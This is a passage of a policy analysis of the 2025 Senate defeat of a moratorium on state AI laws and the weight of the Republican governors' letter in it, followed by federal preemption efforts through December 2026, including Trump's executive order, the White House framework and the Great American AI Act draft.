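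Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told The Verge that the defeat was "entirely due" to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist. Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday and asked for the first hour of the show. They spent much of the day urging listeners to call their senators about what they called "AI amnesty". Davis said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Even if all of them went to Republicans, each Republican senator would have received only about 170 on average, so the calls alone probably did not change many votes.

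Bannon and Davis's private contacts may have mattered more. Bannon said he had told Blackburn that his audience would back her if she abandoned the deal, and around 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had. Her statement came two hours later, so he was clearly in touch with her. But most of the details come from Bannon and Davis, who had strong reason to exaggerate their role, and Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. One outside witness, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told Nguyen that events "basically went down" as the two men described.

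Blackburn's statement that the provision could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" fits both accounts. The legal analysis was about kids and creators, while conservatives were a theme of Davis's account.

Davis may also have helped to keep Trump quiet. He told the Associated Press that he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks to support the provision. Cruz said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". According to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025), Trump's aides were split, and some worried that the moratorium would make it harder for states to regulate social media. Supporters waited overnight for a public statement from Trump, but none came. His silence probably did more to increase the majority to 99 votes than to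 secure the first 51.

Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the failure of a deal that he thought could have "passed easily". On the floor he said that those who hated the moratorium included China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed it. The omission is weak evidence either way about the governors' influence, since a Republican senator explaining a defeat has reason not to blame 17 Republican governors.

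Sanders called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors", and her office announced it under the title *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*. The title is correct about the order of events, but that order doesn't show that her calls caused the removal. Sanders also credited Blackburn with "leading the charge".

Among accounts from sources without a stake, the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives the governors the most credit. It describes "a relentless campaign" by conservatives that had been eroding support for the moratorium before the final vote, and it lists Republican governors first among them. It does not separate the governors' influence from that of the think tanks, activists and state lawmakers who also campaigned against the moratorium.

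### How much the letter mattered

The best argument for the letter's influence is that it made opposition safe for Republicans. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published the day before the letter, described how hard it was for Republican senators to protect their states' AI laws without undermining Trump or their own leaders. The governors showed that this was possible by praising the budget bill and Trump's AI policy while rejecting one provision. A senator who took the same position would be hard to accuse of disloyalty, because 17 of the 27 Republican governors had just taken it.

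The signatories were also well placed to influence Congress. Their states had 32 of the 53 Republican senators, and the signers included the governors of Thune's South Dakota, Mike Johnson's Louisiana and Blackburn's Tennessee.

Opponents of the moratorium used the letter immediately. Cantwell entered it into the Senate record on Sunday evening and read aloud its passage on competition with China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans’ Big Beautiful Bill*. Her office also listed the governors first in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. On Monday Venzke (2025), writing to senators for the American Civil Liberties Union, named all 17 states and quoted the governors at length. But Cantwell, a Democrat, had already opposed the moratorium for weeks. No Republican senator appears to have cited the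 letter publicly before the vote, and Blackburn's floor speech praised "our states" in general.

The timing of Blackburn's deal suggests that the letter did not strengthen her bargaining position. Earlier that week, before the governors wrote, she had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, including the ELVIS Act. On Sunday, two days after her own governor signed the letter asking Congress to remove the provision completely, she accepted a five-year pause with a list of exemptions subject to the burden test, which was much less than she had asked for.

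The letter may have had more effect on Cruz. He had told Axios the previous Tuesday that the provision was "going to remain in the bill", but by Sunday he had agreed to halve the moratorium's length. However, with four Republicans openly against him, he needed to win one back whether or not any governor had written.

It is also hard to find a senator whose vote the letter changed. Of the six Republicans in the counts above, Blackburn and Hawley came from states whose governors signed, but both had written to Thune against the moratorium two days before the governors did. Paul, Ron Johnson, Moran and Collins came from states led by Democrats, so none of their governors signed. The letter may well have swayed John Curtis of Utah. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported before the letter that he disliked federal restrictions on states but had not decided how to vote, and Utah's governor then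 signed it. But neither Gross nor Nguyen counted Curtis among the opponents on Monday.

The letter was therefore probably a minor cause of the result. It added to the pressure on Cruz to find a compromise, and it made it easier for Republicans to give up the moratorium once the compromise had failed. Blackburn decided the outcome by changing her position on Monday. The flaw in the exemptions and the campaign against the deal explain her change better than the letter, which she had already had for three days. Without the governors' letter, the moratorium would most likely still have failed, perhaps by a narrower margin.

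## Republican governors and federal preemption after the vote

The governors' letter did not make clear whether they objected to any federal preemption of state AI laws or only to preemption without federal rules to replace them. Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues refused to support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", which sounds like an objection to preemption in general. But they also complained that states would have to wait for rules Congress had not written, and a finished federal law would resolve that complaint.

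Republicans in Washington tried several more times to override state AI laws in late 2025 and 2026. The narrower reading fits Spencer Cox of Utah best, since he now accepts a federal role in regulating how companies develop AI. It is less clear which reading fits Sanders. Ron DeSantis of Florida, who did not sign the letter, has stated the narrower position most clearly.

### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to StateScoop. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so members often attach unrelated provisions to it. Scalise represents Louisiana, whose governor, Jeff Landry, had signed the June letter.

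Trump had made no public statement on the compromise in June, but on 18 November he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He suggested the defense bill as one way to pass it.

Sanders opposed Trump's proposal within days. She wrote, "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities" (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). DeSantis called the use of the defense bill "an insult to voters".

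Sanders's statement is some evidence for the broader reading of the letter, because she rejected the plan before anyone had published its text. But Scalise had described a ban on enforcement much like the one she had fought in June, and she had little reason to expect federal protections to come with it.

Sanders's office took a milder position soon afterwards. For *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, published on 2 December, Adams (2025) asked the office about the return of the ban. It replied that Sanders "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and looked forward to working with his administration to beat China "and also protect Americans". The reply did not mention preemption or the states.

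The December reply was not quite a retreat from the June letter, which had also praised Trump's AI policy before objecting to one provision. The reply kept the praise and left out the objection, but by then the provision was already failing. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had said that it had "kind of lost its momentum", and Sanders may have seen no point in criticizing the president over it. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) still counted her among the provision's opponents two days later.

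Scalise said on 2 December that the unfinished defense bill would not include preemption, according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). He conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" but said leaders were "looking at other places".

More than 200 state legislators had written to Congress against the plan, and they also called the states "laboratories of democracy". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri accepted that some states had probably passed bad AI rules, but said that Republican states had led the way in tackling deepfake pornography and protecting children online, and that Congress should not "cut their legs out from under them".

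### An order in place of a law

On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* and The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* describe its main instructions:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary must identify state laws that conflict with the order. Within 90 days, the secretary must also say which states can receive the remaining BEAD money, the broadband fund that Cruz had used in June.
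- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules.
- Presidential advisers must draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order's exemptions apply only to the draft law and do not limit the lawsuits or the funding conditions. They cover child safety, AI data center infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI and other areas still to be decided. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not push back on child safety laws, but that was a promise about how it would use the order, and a later official could drop it.

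DeSantis had questioned the plan's legal basis three days before the signing. "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," he wrote, but added that Congress "could, theoretically" do so by passing a law. Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quoted the post and cited tech policy researchers who agreed.

DeSantis was right about this. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, not a federal law, so it does not override state law by itself. It binds states only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president power to bind them on that subject. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority.

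Sacks argued that the federal government could override state AI laws under its power over interstate commerce. But that power belongs to Congress, which had just declined to use it for that purpose.

The order therefore had to work indirectly, and its main legal theory was doubtful. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that interfere with interstate commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that affected farmers in other states. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, cited that ruling in arguing against Sacks. The ruling also weakens Cruz's complaint about large states setting rules for everyone as a reason for courts to step in, though Congress could still act on it.

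Earlier on the day of the signing, Cox asked for a different federal order, one "focused on human flourishing" that would protect children and also strengthen American competitiveness, according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*. His alternative did not bar state laws. This fits either reading of the letter, since Cox wanted federal action but did not offer to give up any state power in return.

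Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had lobbied against the June moratorium, told KSL that he supported a single national framework, but that Congress had to debate and pass it. He objected to an order that threatened states' funding "with no federal standard to replace it with". DeSantis likewise complained that Congress had offered no "coherent regulatory scheme" and had only wanted to stop the states from acting for ten years.

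### The threat to the states

The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that in June 2026, six months after the signing, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and Republicans were among the sponsors.

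But MultiState found that, even without enforcement, the possible loss of broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation. This supports the June 2025 argument that a funding condition can discourage state laws even when its legal force is uncertain.

The White House also put political pressure on Republicans in Utah, where it opposed a state AI bill, and in Florida. DeSantis had proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls, data privacy protections and limits on using a person's likeness without consent. The Florida House sided with the White House and declined to hear the proposal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). Even without federal preemption, a Republican governor who wanted state AI laws could therefore be blocked by his own party's legislators.

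### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House published the recommendations for Congress that the order had called for. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists seven areas that they cover, including child protection, free speech, jobs and preemption of state laws.

Under the framework, states would keep generally applicable laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control of zoning, including where data centers go, and of how their own agencies use AI. Congress would stop states from doing three things:

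- regulating the development of AI;
- placing undue burdens on lawful uses of AI;
- penalizing developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the framework also recommended federal action on parental controls, checking users' ages, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm. But it offered little to replace the state rules on AI development that it would remove. It recommended relying on existing regulators and industry-led standards, with no new federal body to write rules for AI. A governor who objected to preemption only because it would leave AI unregulated could have accepted the child-safety proposals and still opposed those on AI development.

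It is unclear whether any of the 17 signatories took a public position on the framework. After Trump signed the order, Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal had defeated the moratorium, offered to help him draft a federal law, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. MultiState credits her with the first legislative text for a federal framework, which covered consumer safety, children, intellectual property and online platform liability.

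### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican supporter of the 2025 moratorium, released a different proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and only for three years. It would not preempt laws on the use or deployment of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

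The draft also contained federal rules requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". It defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would preempt California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on watermarking AI content. It would also replace California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models with federal standards, which state attorneys general could enforce.

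The table compares how the March framework and the June draft would probably have treated the laws behind the governors' letter, judging by the published descriptions of the two proposals.

| Law | White House framework | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 977 (child sexual abuse material) | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| Arkansas Act 159 (likeness and voice) | Uncertain, because Congress might write its own rule | Enforceable |
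| Arkansas Act 827, lawsuits against developers | Probably blocked | Uncertain |
| Utah's disclosure law | Depends on what counts as an undue burden | Enforceable |

The draft separated building AI from using it, much as a startup group had recommended during the 2025 fight. It left nearly all of the governors' examples intact. Act 827 is the hardest to classify, because a duty to put safeguards in an image generator could count as a rule about developing the model or about offering it to the public.

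If the governors objected only to preemption without federal rules, this draft addressed most of their objection. Some critics of the moratorium still rejected it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that it turned the existing floor of state protections into "a federal ceiling", so that states could not respond to new harms as the technology changed. Sanders's doubts in June 2025 about how quickly Congress would act support this objection. On this view, even a federal law with real rules is a poor substitute for state power, because Congress may take years to update it. The three-year limit would reduce this problem, but AI could change a lot in that time.

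No signatory is known to have endorsed or opposed the Obernolte draft. A week after its release, DeSantis responded to a separate report that the White House and its allies in Congress might attach preemption to another technology bill. He wrote that preempting the states without "a sensible federal framework" was "just an amnesty for Big Tech", but did not say whether the Obernolte draft would provide such a framework.

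Members of both parties strongly criticized the draft. In July, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a narrower bill based on it, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

### The governors' principles

News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by late September, Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI before the midterm elections, except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs. A few days later, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and chair of the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan group of governors on AI. "The governors cannot just sit on our hands," he said in ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026).

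The National Governors Association published the group's principles on 22 November. Moore led the work with Cox, Mike Braun of Indiana and Josh Stein of North Carolina, according to the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Of the group's two Republican leaders, Cox had signed the June 2025 letter and Braun had not.

The principles make the federal government responsible for the national and international risks of developing AI. States would keep the power to protect their residents and to govern how people and organizations use AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reported that the governors also wanted independent safety reviews of advanced models and a requirement that developers report serious security breaches and safety incidents. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other.

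This is the best evidence that Cox never objected to all preemption. He and the other three leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws, which is weaker than asking it not to override any. They also asked it to work with the states on national standards. The June letter had not distinguished between AI development and use, or named any part of AI regulation that the governors were willing to leave to the federal government.

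The principles leave room for disagreement, because giving the federal government responsibility for a risk does not necessarily stop states from adding stricter rules. California could accept that Congress should regulate the most advanced models and still want to keep its own law until Congress did so, or even afterwards. A preemption bill would have to settle whether states could keep such laws, and the governors could split over that.

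The principles are also weak evidence about the other signatories, and the views of the 15 besides Sanders and Cox are hard to establish. Michigan Public reported that many Republican governors opposed Trump's order, but named only Cox and DeSantis. The others may have spoken to local reporters or lobbied Congress privately, so their absence from national coverage does not show that they changed their minds. There is no clear case of a signatory publicly reversing position.

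### Preemption in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI laws, and Trump's order remains in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC had contested every federal move toward preemption since the order. EPIC's argument is close to the one DeSantis made before Trump signed the order.

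Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They are very unlikely to pass a bare moratorium, and Republicans will no longer be able to put one into a budget bill by a party-line vote, as they tried in 2025.

A federal law with real rules has a better chance in Congress, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats toward lighter regulation than many of them want. Trump's administration has also asked that any federal framework include preemption. The most likely bargain would therefore give Democrats some federal rules for AI developers in exchange for limits on state rules. Cox and DeSantis have left room to accept such a deal, while Sanders has not said whether she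 would.
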